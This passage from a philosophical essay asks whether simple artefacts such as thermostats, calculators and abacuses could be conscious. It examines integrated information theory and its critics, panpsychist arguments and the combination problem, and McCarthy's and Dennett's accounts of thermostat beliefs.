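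The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* says that integrated information theory (IIT) requires physical integration, not merely functional integration. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) concludes from this that functionalism about consciousness is false if IIT is true, since even a flawless simulation of a brain wouldn't make a conventional computer conscious.

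Tononi and Koch defend this by pointing out that a simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. This analogy works only if consciousness is like mass. A simulation of a calculator really adds, because adding depends only on turning one set of symbols into another. Functionalists think consciousness is more like adding than like mass, so the star example gives them no reason to abandon that view.

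### The calculator and the nation

A pocket calculator's adding circuit passes carries from the units to the tens and from the tens to the hundreds, but never back. Cutting the connection from the tens to the units therefore changes nothing, so the circuit's φs is zero. By contrast, the two circuits in each memory cell act on each other, so cutting the connection in either direction makes a difference.

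A calculator also sends results back into its registers, so the whole chip contains loops, but the connections between its modules are narrow, like those in a larger computer. The theory probably implies that the calculator isn't conscious but contains many separate complexes about the size of a memory cell. Their experiences, if that is the right word, wouldn't be about arithmetic. They would be much the same whether the chip was working out 7 + 5 or a square root, and whether it carried digits or looked up every answer in a table.

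This is an inference from the small computers that Findlay and colleagues studied, not a calculation for an actual chip. Marshall and colleagues claim only that the functions a computer performs don't make it conscious. They think researchers still have to study whether its physical causal power could make it conscious.

Under integrated information theory, Block's nation of people lacks consciousness for a different reason. Each citizen's brain contains a complex with a very high φs, and no complex can overlap another, so Tononi and Boly conclude that groups of people aren't conscious. By the same reasoning, a vast abacus and its user don't together have a mind. This agrees with most people's intuitions. Oddly, though, if the citizens became so tightly connected that the nation's φs exceeded that of every smaller or larger set it overlapped, the nation would become conscious and the citizens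 would stop being conscious, even if they went on talking as before.

### Aaronson's decoding circuit and Tononi's grid

Aaronson argues that a high Φ isn't enough for consciousness, because a very simple calculation can have one. He uses an earlier definition of Φ, which involves dividing a system's variables into two groups. For each group, he measures how much its next values vary when the other group's present values are random, then adds the two amounts. Φ is the total for the division where that total is lowest relative to the size of the smaller group.

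His system multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table called a Vandermonde matrix. With two numbers, *a* and *b*, the outputs are *a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*. We can keep them between 0 and 6 by taking the remainder after dividing by 7. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, the outputs are 5 and 0. If *b* changes to 3, they become 6 and 2. When one input varies and the other stays fixed, each output can take all seven values, so log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, passes in each direction. The total of 5.6 bits is the most information two such numbers can hold.

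Longer lists behave in the same way, since every group of outputs depends as much as possible on every group of inputs. All divisions are then equally weak for their size, so the definition doesn't settle which one to use, and they give very different totals. Aaronson solves this by making half the outputs copies of the other half, which gives the system a definite Φ equal to half its information content. He had to reduce integration, in the ordinary sense, to get a large value, and he takes this as a sign that the measure isn't robust.

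Aaronson says that with 10^14 variables, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for a human brain. On the measure he uses, the system would then be more conscious than a person, even though it only evaluates a polynomial at a series of points. Engineers use the same kind of calculation in the decoders that correct errors when a player reads a compact disc or a DVD.

A defender could reply that real logic gates have only a few connections each, so a physical version of the system would have a lower Φ. Aaronson answers that engineers know how to build networks, called expanders, that have few connections per gate but can't be split into two large parts without cutting many connections. Some widely used error-correcting codes depend on expanders.

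Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply, which Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the conclusion about the decoder and added that, according to IIT, even a flat square grid of XOR gates can be conscious. An XOR gate with two inputs turns on when exactly one input is on. Aaronson puts Φ at about √*n* for a grid of *n* gates and at a small constant for the same gates in a line.

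A square grid has more integrated information than a line with the same number of gates because cutting it in half severs more links between neighbours. With 10,000 gates, the cut severs 100 links in the grid and one in the line. Herzog and colleagues' line of 10^10 neurons would therefore have very little integrated information, as they would expect, but the same number of units in a square grid would have about 100,000 times as much.

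Tononi argues that common sense is a poor guide, since it once led people to believe that the sun went round the earth. Aaronson replies that we need some clear cases to know what a word refers to. If a new thermometer gave a lower reading for boiling water than for ice, we would conclude that it didn't measure temperature. He thinks a theory that implies a grid of logic gates is conscious has failed in the same way.

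This is a good reply if we are as sure about grids as we are about boiling water. But temperature has many clear cases at both ends of the scale, whereas with consciousness each of us has one certain case and judges the rest by their resemblance to it. Aaronson is confident that a grid isn't conscious because it shows nothing like intelligent behaviour, but whether consciousness requires such behaviour is part of the dispute.

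Tononi's appeal to neuroscience has a similar weakness. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, over four times as many as the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. IIT explains this well because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. Aaronson objects that the cerebellum might have its own separate consciousness, which the person couldn't report. If Tononi rejects that idea as implausible, he relies on the same kind of judgment he asks Aaronson to give up about the grid.

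Tononi can answer that he needs the cerebellum only as evidence about the person's own consciousness. Removing it leaves that consciousness almost unchanged, and IIT explains why. But then the observation is evidence only about which parts of a brain contribute to the person's experience. It leaves open whether a part that doesn't contribute has an experience of its own.

Tononi also asks his reader to look at a blank wall. He says the experience, though seemingly empty, contains a great many places, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, and nearer or further away. He thinks a grid could have an experience with this structure. Aaronson answers that a rope also looks structured, since each point is to the left or right of every other, yet according to IIT a line of gates is not conscious.

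Tononi and Boly later add that much of the back of the human cortex is organised like a hierarchy of grids, and that interfering with these areas can alter a person's experience of space. This makes it reasonable to think that grids in the brain help produce spatial experience. But the evidence doesn't show that a grid is enough by itself, because every grid we can test in this way belongs to a person with a whole brain.

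### The unfolding argument

The wiring that IIT relies on need not affect behaviour. For any recurrent system, an engineer can design a feedforward one that gives the same responses, at least for a limited time, by replacing each loop with a series of copies. A pair of units that exchange signals for five steps becomes five layers of two units, with signals passing only from one layer to the next.

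We can "unfold" a thermostat that has a memory. At 20 °C, the original thermostat heats the room if its last reading outside the 19–21 °C band was below the band, and leaves the heater off if that reading was above it. An unfolded version could pass its last ten readings along a row of storage units and set the heater from those. If it took a reading every minute, it would behave exactly like the original until the room had stayed within the band for more than ten minutes. A longer row would delay the difference for as long as we liked.

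In 2019 Doerig and colleagues turned this into an argument against IIT and other theories that tie consciousness to recurrent connections:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness by what people report and do.
2. Any recurrent system has a feedforward counterpart that reports and does the same things.
3. According to IIT, the recurrent system may be conscious, but the feedforward one isn't.
4. So no experiment based on reports and behaviour could confirm this difference.
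5. So IIT is either false or untestable.

Tononi and Boly reply that the argument assumes what it should prove. Earlier versions of IIT had already used the equivalence between recurrent and feedforward systems to show that behaviour doesn't settle whether a system is conscious. If we define consciousness by what a system does, two systems that do the same things must be alike in consciousness, but if we define it by what introspection reveals, its physical basis can depend on internal organisation. Their position is close to Block's view of the giant lookup table, while Pelczar would treat the two systems alike.

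The reply succeeds against the claim that IIT is false, but less so against the claim that it is untestable. Even if consciousness isn't a matter of behaviour, reports are the main evidence we have about it. A better defence is to test IIT on people, whose reports we have reason to trust, and then extend it to other systems. Marshall and colleagues take this approach and say that confidence in what the theory implies about machines should depend on how well it has done with humans.

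But those tests compare, for example, people who are awake with people under anaesthesia, who differ in many ways besides integrated information. They can't compare a person with their own unfolded copy. A rival theory could therefore agree with IIT about every human case but disagree about the unfolded thermostat. The choice would then depend on which theory better explained human consciousness.

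### Space tiled with tiny subjects

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, defend the theory against some of its critics but think its mathematics needs major repairs. They ask what the theory implies for any patch of matter, rather than for a diagram of units. Since each complex excludes everything that overlaps it, they conclude that complexes tile space and time without gaps, so that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one complex at any moment. The borders shift as matter moves. Most complexes are tiny, and Tononi calls these "ontological dust".

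On this view, every region of matter contains experience or something close to it. But the regress argument's third premise is false, since a conscious system can differ only slightly from a simpler one that isn't a complex. A thermostat can therefore contain many tiny subjects without being a subject itself. The problem of how small experiences combine into a large one also takes a different form, because a large complex replaces the smaller ones when it forms.

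For readers who dislike the word "panpsychism", Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the dust "proto-conscious" and keeping "conscious" for structures above some level of complexity. This would bring back a threshold for using the word "conscious", but it wouldn't change what the theory implies about the dust.

Barrett and colleagues also deny that a high Φ has to mean more consciousness. One value of Φ describes a single moment. They propose to describe a system over time by its average Φ, how much the structure of its experience varies, and how complex that structure is. A large grid in which every gate is off would score highly only on the first measure. Its experience would be an empty, unchanging space. They conclude that the grid would be only minimally conscious, however large it was.

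Barrett and colleagues suggest that an inactive grid would have an experience only when it was first assembled, because it never enters a new state afterwards. This makes Aaronson's examples less alarming, but Tononi may not be able to accept this defence. Tononi and Boly hold that an experience is a structure that exists here and now, not a process. They also describe vivid meditative states without thoughts or objects. On their view, an unchanging grid could keep having an intense experience of empty space. The defence also works less well against a busy decoding circuit, whose states change all the time.

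### Why nobody has calculated Φ for a thermostat

According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. Researchers have computed it only for toy models, in which a few units change state in regular steps and have no smaller parts.

One difficulty is the size of the search. A system of only 100 units has more than 10^30 subsets, each of which is a candidate complex. There are also about 6 × 10^29 ways to divide the full set into two groups, and IIT allows divisions into more than two. Anyone analyzing a real object would have to repeat the search for every possible choice of units, from atoms to large components, and every length of time step.

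A more basic problem, which a faster computer wouldn't solve, is that the formula doesn't always have an answer. It requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. Many descriptions of real systems don't provide this, because what happens next also depends on earlier states. For instance, if we describe a heated room only by its temperature, we can't tell from a current reading of 20 °C whether it will get warmer. That depends on whether the heater is on, which depends on earlier temperatures. Including the heater fixes this description, but IIT has to compare every possible description to find the one with the highest φs, and some of them will always have this problem. Barrett and colleagues say that the usual descriptions of brains have it too.

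The formula also treats a system's possible states as equally likely in advance, which requires a limited number of states. The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously and has no precise limits, and the same is true of the fields in fundamental physics. Barrett and colleagues think the theory may need a new version written in terms of continuous fields.

Experimenters therefore use substitutes for Φ. The most successful one measures how varied the brain's electrical response is after a magnetic pulse. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, as IIT predicts, and doctors use the measure to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues call it a proxy rather than an approximation, because no one can say how far it is from the true value. They compare it to using a country's economic output to judge its standard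 of living. They also note that the results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably global workspace theory too.

The value of zero for a one-way circuit is more secure than any of the larger values, because it follows from the wiring alone and needs no long search. But it applies only to the description of the thermostat as a strip and a switch. Establishing that the thermostat as a whole has no experience would require comparing that description with all the finer and coarser ones, and the theory doesn't yet define how to do so.

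## What panpsychism implies about artefacts

Most panpsychists first argue that experience belongs to the basic ingredients of the world, and then ask which larger things have it too. Unlike integrated information theorists, they don't use a measure to decide this, and they disagree about whether a thermostat has experience.

### The continuity argument

Clifford's version of the continuity argument, from 1874, relied on the lack of any obvious point in evolution where consciousness began. He concluded that even an amoeba in our blood has something "inconceivably simple to us" that is of the same nature as our own consciousness, in words that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, gave a version that doesn't depend on looking for such a point:

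1. Evolution only rearranges materials that were there from the beginning.
2. Rearranging materials that have no experience can't produce experience.
3. Some products of evolution, such as people, have experience.
4. So the original materials had experience in some form.

For premise 1, James points out that the atoms in our brains once drifted in a nebula. For premise 2, he says that nobody can make sense of the phrase "a motion became a feeling". Calling the earliest consciousness "nascent" doesn't help, because a small amount of something new is still new. He compares using the word to a girl in a novel excusing her illegitimate baby by saying it was very small.

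James thought that anyone who believed in continuous evolution had to accept the conclusion. He didn't endorse it himself, and he spent much of the chapter attacking the resulting theory of "mind-dust".

Critics mostly reject premise 2, because rearranging things often produces new properties, such as the liquidity of water, which no single water molecule has. The philosopher Galen Strawson replies that we can see why water is liquid once we know that its molecules slide past one another. He thinks we have no similar explanation for experience, so its appearance would be a miracle unless the ingredients already had some experience.

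This reply shows only that we lack an explanation. Somebody may find one later, or, as Colin McGinn thinks, there may be one that human minds can't grasp. Panpsychists also can't yet explain how small experiences make up a large one. The argument is therefore not a proof, but it is a fair reason to investigate panpsychism.

Even if premise 2 is true, the conclusion may be too strong. James himself rejected a similar inference from Leibniz, who held that we must faintly hear each wave to hear the roar of the sea. James answered that a pound weight can tip a balance that an ounce doesn't move at all, even though each ounce of the pound contributes. Particles might likewise contribute to experience without having any themselves.

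### The intrinsic nature argument

The second argument has its modern source in Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). It begins with physics and not with evolution:

1. Physics describes only what matter does.
2. Matter must also have an intrinsic nature, a way it is in itself.
3. The only matter whose intrinsic nature we know anything about is the matter of our own brains, and that nature includes experience.
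4. The simplest hypothesis is that other matter has the same sort of nature.
5. So experience is probably part of the nature of matter in general.

In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, Goff illustrates premise 1 with an electron. To know its mass is to know how it resists acceleration and attracts other things with mass, and to know its charge is to know what it repels and attracts. We can know both without knowing what the electron is apart from its behaviour.

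Some philosophers reject premise 2 and hold that an electron is nothing more than its dispositions to behave in certain ways. The usual reply, a version of which Russell gave, is that we understand a disposition only if we understand what it leads to. We know what flammability is because we know what burning is. If burning is only another disposition, and so is whatever burning leads to, we never reach anything we understand.

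Premise 4 seems weaker, because brains are an unusual sample of matter. Their matter is arranged in a very rare way, and we are aware of its nature only while it is active in certain ways. The same neurons are present in dreamless sleep, apparently without any experience. A panpsychist can say that the particles still have experiences while the person has none, but then the person's waking experience isn't direct evidence about the particles either.

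Goff defends his view by arguing that one kind of intrinsic nature is simpler than two. He points out that physicists preferred Einstein's special relativity to Lorentz's earlier theory because it was simpler, although both made the same predictions. The physicist Sean Carroll, quoted in Closer to Truth's *Panpsychisms overview*, objects that drawing conclusions about the best-understood parts of reality from the least understood is "the tail wagging the dog". Goff's hypothesis doesn't conflict with physics by changing its equations, but it may still fit physics badly. Barry Dainton points out that no time passes for a photon, whereas experience seems to take time.

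### From particles to thermostats

Suppose that both arguments succeed and every electron in a thermostat has some experience. The continuity argument then implies that the thermostat's materials have experience, but not that every arrangement of them has an experience of its own. The intrinsic nature argument doesn't imply that every arrangement does either. It fills a gap in physics, which describes what basic things do but not what they are apart from what they do. There is no similar gap for a thermostat, because we can already say that it is a strip, some contacts and some wiring.

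A person's confidence that thermostats are conscious can be lower than their confidence in panpsychism. Suppose someone thinks panpsychism has a 40% chance of being true and that, if it is, there is a 10% chance that thermostats have experience as wholes. Panpsychism then adds only 4 percentage points to the probability that thermostats are conscious. *What does panpsychism entail about AI consciousness?* makes the same point about artificial intelligence.

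### Aggregates and true individuals

Many panpsychists distinguish individuals, which have experience as wholes, from aggregates, in which only the parts have experience. Leibniz compared a portion of matter to a pond full of fish, which contains many living things but isn't itself a fish. An animal, by contrast, has a soul, or dominant monad, in addition to the countless monads of its body.

Alfred North Whitehead held that the world is made of brief events, each with a trace of mentality. In a living body, these events work together, so their mental side affects what the body does. In lifeless matter, they "thwart each other, and average out", leaving almost no overall effect. Charles Hartshorne and David Ray Griffin, who developed Whitehead's philosophy, called an animal a "compound individual" because it has experiences as a whole in addition to those of its cells. A rock's parts also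 have experiences, but the rock as a whole does not.

By this standard all three devices are aggregates. A thermostat's strip bends because trillions of atoms move slightly further apart on average, and no single atom's movement matters. The atoms in an abacus bead move together as it slides along its rod. Engineers design a calculator's chip so that the random movements of single electrons don't affect the answer.

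But brains rely on averages too. A nerve impulse depends on the combined effect of a great many ions crossing a membrane, and biologists can explain it without mentioning any coordination among the ions' experiences. Whitehead's followers need to show that something in a brain escapes this averaging, and they have little support from physiology.

The French philosopher Raymond Ruyer held that whether a thing is a subject depends on how its parts interact. In a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* (Roelofs 2019), Ruyer compares a machine to a crowd. The molecules of a machine may be subjects, as the people in a crowd are, but neither the machine nor the crowd is one, because their parts interact only superficially and step by step. Roelofs doubts that this marks a basic difference between machines and organisms, because signals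 in a brain also pass step by step, from one neuron to the next.

A newer proposal would exclude calculators in particular. According to *Non-analogical panpsychism*, Arvan and Maley argued in 2022 that even if panpsychism is true, digital systems can't have coherent experience as wholes, because digital representations leave out information about what they represent. A calculator might treat both 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts as "on", for example. A thermostat's strip bends a little further with each fraction of a degree, so it would be a better candidate for coherent experience than a calculator's chip, although the thermostat's switch discards most of this detail.

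*Non-analogical panpsychism* defends the possibility of conscious AI against the argument that digital computers can't be conscious because their arithmetic ignores some of the chip's physical properties. One reason to doubt that argument is that the ignored properties still exist in the chip, such as the difference between 4.9 and 5.1 volts when both count as the same digit. If experience is the intrinsic nature of physical things, it isn't obvious why it should matter that the arithmetic ignores some of their properties.

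### The regress one level up

Roelofs thinks that panpsychists shouldn't try to separate individuals from aggregates at all. The argument resembles the regress argument, but it concerns which composite things are subjects:

1. A person is a composite thing with experience.
2. A series of arrangements leads from matter organised like a brain to matter organised like a table leg, with only a slight difference at each step.
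3. Any sharp line in this series would be arbitrary.
4. A fundamental property can't have a blurred border, and experience is fundamental.
5. So every composite thing has experience.

The conclusion covers thermostats, calculators and abacuses, as well as the air in a room, the solar system, and the front half of a trout together with the back half of a turkey. David Lewis called this last object a "trout-turkey" when he argued that any collection of things makes up a whole. *Thoughts On AI Consciousness* (2025) also starts from a very broad claim, that everything in the universe has a first-person perspective associated with it.

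Premise 3 is open to the same reply as Goff's argument from vagueness, since a simple law like integrated information theory's can draw a sharp line that isn't arbitrary. A panpsychist who adopts such a law can reject Roelofs's conclusion, but needs independent support for the law.

Roelofs tries to make the conclusion easier to accept by arguing that a brain's experiences aren't additional to those of the person it belongs to, so counting both as conscious doesn't double the amount of consciousness in the world. Likewise, the trout-turkey adds a subject but no new experience. Roelofs also thinks that people who ask whether a fish is conscious usually want to know whether it has an interesting kind of consciousness, with features such as attention and memory that a table lacks.

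### James's hundred feelings

All of this assumes that small subjects can make up a larger one. James thought they couldn't. He wrote that a hundred feelings, however closely packed together, would each remain the same feeling, unaware of the others. A feeling belonging to the whole group would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could deduce it from the first hundred. In another example, he gives each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However hard they think of their words, nobody is aware of the whole sentence.

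Philosophers now call this the combination problem. James based it on the general claim that things combine only by affecting something else. The particles of a statue make one statue for a spectator, but in themselves they are only particles. Similarly, the beads of an abacus make the number 12 only for someone who can read them. A mind doesn't seem to need a spectator to make it a single thing, so James concluded that it can't be a combination.

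This reason implies that there are no composite objects at all, not just no composite minds. More recent versions are specifically about minds. Sam Coleman argues that a point of view excludes everything outside it. If one subject experiences only red and another only blue, a subject that combined their points of view would have to experience only red and also only blue, which is impossible.

Goff asks us to conceive of a "micro-experiential zombie", a being physically just like a person, whose particles all have experiences but who has none as a whole. If such a being is possible, the experiences of particles aren't enough to make up a person's. Some panpsychists reject materialism because they can conceive of ordinary zombies, and they can't easily trust that thought experiment while dismissing Goff's.

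The claim that a thermostat is conscious raises the same problem in a simpler form. Even if every atom in the thermostat's metal strip has some minimal experience, we need a reason to think that these experiences combine into an experience of the room being cold.

### Joining two small networks

Herzog and colleagues imagine connecting two separate networks of three neurons, each of which is conscious. The two might merge into one unified consciousness. They might stay separate, as some researchers think happens in people whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. Or new groups of neurons might form, each with a small consciousness of its own. Herzog and colleagues think it is far from obvious why adding conscious parts together should produce the single consciousness that we seem to have.

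Physical connections matter in human brains. James pointed out that cutting the nerve paths between a man's auditory centre and the rest of his cortex separates the words he hears from his other ideas. If feelings joined up in a mental world of their own, cutting a nerve shouldn't stop them from joining. A panpsychist therefore needs an account in which combination depends on physical connections, or at least one that explains why they make a difference.

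Subjects seem to come in whole numbers. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Combining Minds* says, we don't normally imagine that a room could contain 1.75 subjects. But connections vary in strength, so if an engineer strengthens the link between the two networks very gradually, it is hard to say when two subjects would become one.

### Sharing experiences

Roelofs can avoid that question. On the view that every composite is conscious, the six neurons form 63 groups, counting single neurons and the whole set, and each group is a subject before anyone connects the networks. Connecting them changes how the experiences in the existing subjects affect one another but creates no new subject.

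Roelofs explains a group's experiences by proposing that a whole shares the experiences of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* compares this to an office chair with a 20-pound base and a 20-pound seat. The chair weighs 40 pounds, not 80, because its weight is the weight of its parts. If experience works like weight, there is no experience beyond those of the parts to explain.

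Comparing a thermostat's consciousness to a chair's weight answers James's puzzle, but it implies that calling the thermostat conscious adds little to saying that its particles are conscious. Once we know the weights of a chair's parts, we learn nothing new from the weight of the whole. Being conscious in this sense wouldn't give the thermostat the three simple experiences that Chalmers imagined.

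Roelofs uses a separate principle for richer minds. When an experience plays a functional role in one part of a system, the whole shares it in that role only to the extent that the part is sensitive to, controls and coordinates with the rest of the system. Strengthening the link between the two networks can therefore make their shared mind gradually more unified. Of the three devices, an unused abacus meets this condition least, because its rods don't affect one another. A calculator's circuits coordinate much more, but we would still need to find experiences in them that play functional roles the whole could share.

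### Whether subjects can overlap

Sharing requires one subject to be part of another. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, argues that this never happens and that every theory of consciousness should rule it out. Her claim is only about unified consciousness, in which several experiences belong to a single point of view, so a conscious thing could still have conscious parts in some other sense. A crowd, for example, contains conscious people without being conscious in this unified way.

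She shows that overlap is a difficulty for other views as well as panpsychism. A global workspace minus any one neuron is usually also a global workspace. If a global workspace is enough for consciousness, then without a further rule, a workspace theorist has to accept a huge number of overlapping subjects in one head.

Some evidence seems to favour overlap between subjects. The Hogan twins, who are joined at the head, share much sensory information. Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, and Krista can see through one of Tatiana's. Several philosophers think the twins share some experiences but not others. The evidence is also compatible with each twin having her own, very similar experience caused by the same signals.

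Mørch finds the earlier arguments against overlap unconvincing as they stand. Pierfrancesco Basile, for example, argues that coffee tastes slightly different in Naples and in Edinburgh because everything else we experience affects the taste. If so, two subjects with different overall experiences could never share exactly the same taste. Mørch calls this argument powerful, but says it isn't obvious that experiences depend on one another so completely.

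If subjects can't overlap, a panpsychist has to choose whether a thermostat or its particles are subjects. For someone who began by arguing that basic things have experience, it is much more natural to choose the particles and deny that the thermostat is a subject.

### New subjects

Other panpsychists hold that a larger subject comes into existence when smaller ones interact in the right way, rather than being made up of them. Gregg Rosenberg and Godehard Brüntrup think the smaller subjects continue to exist alongside it. William Seager and Mørch think the smaller subjects fuse into it and stop being separate, so joining the two networks could leave one subject where there had been two.

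David Papineau objects to emergence because a new fundamental subject ought to make a physical difference, and biologists have found no sign of one in brains. The same reasoning counts even more strongly against a subject in a thermostat, since engineers can predict when the device will switch using only the properties of its strip and contacts. This is good evidence that a thermostat isn't an emergent subject if such subjects always bring new powers. If they don't, the test can't be used to determine whether thermostats or brains are subjects.

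Emergence also weakens the case for panpsychism. Goff, Seager and Allen-Hermanson (2022) ask in *Notes to Panpsychism* why someone who accepts unexplained laws that produce human experience from particle experience shouldn't instead accept laws that produce it from ordinary matter. Someone who preferred the second kind of law could still hold that humans are subjects of experience without attributing experiences to particles.

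Goff has also considered a relation, "phenomenal bonding", that joins small subjects into a larger one. Dainton and Gregory Miller suggest that this is the relation between experiences that a person has together, such as seeing a cup and smelling the coffee in it. We know this relation from our own experience, but can't check whether the atoms in a metal strip are related in this way. If the relation held between any two things, every object would be a subject, but if it held only in brains, none of the three devices would be.

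### Ingredients that aren't experiences

Panprotopsychists avoid positing small subjects by giving basic things only protophenomenal properties, the ingredients of experience that Chalmers considered. These ingredients aren't themselves experiences, but ordinary materialists would say the same of whatever they think experience consists of. Panprotopsychists therefore add that physics doesn't describe protophenomenal properties, and that somebody who fully understood these properties could work out from them what it is like to be a given person.

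Coleman defends a version on which the basic properties are qualities like the redness of a visual experience, except that nobody is experiencing them. An organism experiences a quality when that quality plays the right role in its mental life. The metal in a thermostat might then have such a quality without there being anything it is like to be the thermostat.

On this version, particles aren't subjects, so there are no subjects to combine. But it faces the same question about thermostats as functionalism does. We still have to know which role makes a quality an experienced one, and whether a thermostat's strip and switch can give a quality a minimal version of that role.

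### Starting from the whole universe

Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is conscious and that the experience of people and animals depends on it. On this view, the universe needn't be intelligent, and its experience might be a mess. Because cosmopsychists don't build large subjects out of small ones, they don't face James's problem of how a hundred feelings could combine into one.

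Cosmopsychism faces the reverse difficulty, which Miri Albahari calls the "decombination problem". We can conceive of a conscious universe that contains no smaller subjects, so cosmopsychists have to explain why ours contains people, and whether it also contains conscious thermostats. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, Goff proposes a mixed view on which the subjects that arise are genuinely new, but the qualities of their experiences come from what was already there. This view still leaves open which physical systems give rise to new subjects.

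In Scientific American's *Sentient Robots, Conscious Spoons and Other Cheerful Follies*, the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup accepts that consciousness is the intrinsic nature of the physical world, but denies that particles or spoons are subjects. He calls particles the "pixels" of experience because we know about them only through perception. He thinks that inferring that a conscious subject consists of particle-sized subjects is the same mistake as inferring that a person shown on a television screen consists of pixels.

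The analogy is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that particles are only features of perception. Physicists use particles to explain events that nobody perceives, such as reactions inside stars, whereas pixels can't be used to explain anything about the person on the screen.

Kastrup's second argument is about boundaries. There is no exact place where a river stops and the ocean begins, and he thinks the boundaries of all inanimate objects similarly depend on how we name things. He argues that a subject's boundary is definite because it depends on what the subject perceives within itself. He concludes that only living organisms and the universe as a whole are subjects, which excludes thermostats, calculators and abacuses.

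A thermostat's boundary depends on how we choose to draw it, but an organism's physical boundary isn't perfectly definite either, since it is unclear whether a person includes the air in their lungs or the bacteria in their gut. Kastrup can answer that the range of a person's perceptions sets the person's boundary. To use that test on a thermostat, we would first have to know whether it perceives anything, which is the question the test was meant to answer.

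### Whether panpsychism ends the regress

The answers differ both about the two networks and about the thermostat:

| View | Connecting two conscious networks | The thermostat as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Roelofs | no new subjects, but closer coordination | has experience, but nothing like a mind |
| Emergence alongside the parts | may add a third subject | a subject only if a law makes it one |
| Fusion | may leave one subject | probably an aggregate |
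| Panprotopsychism | depends on how the ingredients combine | probably no experience |
| Kastrup's cosmopsychism | networks are subjects only if they are living organisms | not a subject |

If basic things have experience, as panpsychists hold, then experience does not disappear from the world anywhere in the series from human to thermostat, and nobody has to explain how it first arose from matter without any. But most people who ask about a thermostat want to know whether the device itself has experience. Panpsychists who treat it as an aggregate, whose parts have experience but which has none of its own, must say what makes a mouse different. Like everyone else, they have to choose between a sharp line and a blurred one between the things that have experience of their own and the things that don't.

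Roelofs's version does better here because it only has to distinguish bare experience from the richer kind, not subjects from other things, and the border between the two kinds of experience can be vague without causing a problem. However, it implies a vast number of subjects, and the richer kind of experience still depends on functional organisation. To decide whether a thermostat has more of it than an abacus or a spoon, Roelofs has to look at how the parts of each work together, as a functionalist would.

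## Whether a thermostat can want or suffer

Even if a thermostat had the flash of experience that Chalmers considered, it could suffer only if that flash could feel bad. A thermostat might also have a goal without any experience, or a belief without any goal. Some philosophers and computer scientists readily say that thermostats have beliefs and goals, which raises the question of how much closer that brings thermostats to suffering.

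### Belief without experience

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. He ascribed three beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on or about its own beliefs. By "legitimate" he meant that the ascription expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. He granted that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat isn't very useful, because people can understand how it works without doing so.

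Searle objected in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. People hold beliefs strongly or weakly, nervously or dogmatically, and he thought it absurd to look for any of this in a piece of metal on the wall. He added that if McCarthy were right, minds would be everywhere, and McCarthy's theory couldn't explain what distinguishes minds from other things.

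Searle admitted that he was asserting his starting fact without argument. The worry that minds would be everywhere is more serious, but McCarthy's criteria don't imply that they are. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied that all machines, down to telephones, light switches and calculators, have beliefs. A thermostat can qualify because saying it has beliefs may be the best way to express what somebody knows about it. A child who has never heard of bimetallic strips can understand that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool" it into turning off the furnace. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. Arithmetic works better if it includes one, even though nobody needs arithmetic to count a single object.

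A belief in McCarthy's sense doesn't require experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* similarly notes that a program might create understanding without creating consciousness. Someone could therefore accept that the thermostat has all three beliefs and still agree with Searle that it has no inner life.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that we can predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. He calls this the intentional strategy, and he holds that any system whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really is a believer.

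If a thing has beliefs and wants whenever attributing them predicts its behaviour, too many things seem to qualify. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it wouldn't move and chose its beliefs to match. An abacus that nobody is using is excluded for the same reason.

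Engineers don't need the strategy for thermostats either, which raises the objection that a thermostat is a believer only to people who don't know how it works. Dennett replies that even Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would miss something real. He thinks a stockbroker could order the same 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, and the Martians would see no pattern in them. A thermostat has a much smaller pattern of this kind, since a metal strip, a tube of mercury or an electronic sensor can all turn on the heating in a cold room.

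But Dennett thinks that a thermostat's beliefs have hardly any content. An engineer could connect the same mechanism to different parts and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its belief amounts only to "the A is too F". He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear to hear complaints, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to give the device another job without reorganising it, until we would say that it has beliefs about the warmth of this room. Dennett finds no "magic moment" when belief begins, so he thinks belief has a blurred border, an idea that is very controversial when applied to consciousness.

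This is a good answer to Searle about belief. It treats the difference between people and thermostats as enormous, but still one of degree. It doesn't help with experience, because we can predict a system's behaviour very well without learning whether it experiences anything.

### When a goal is frustrated

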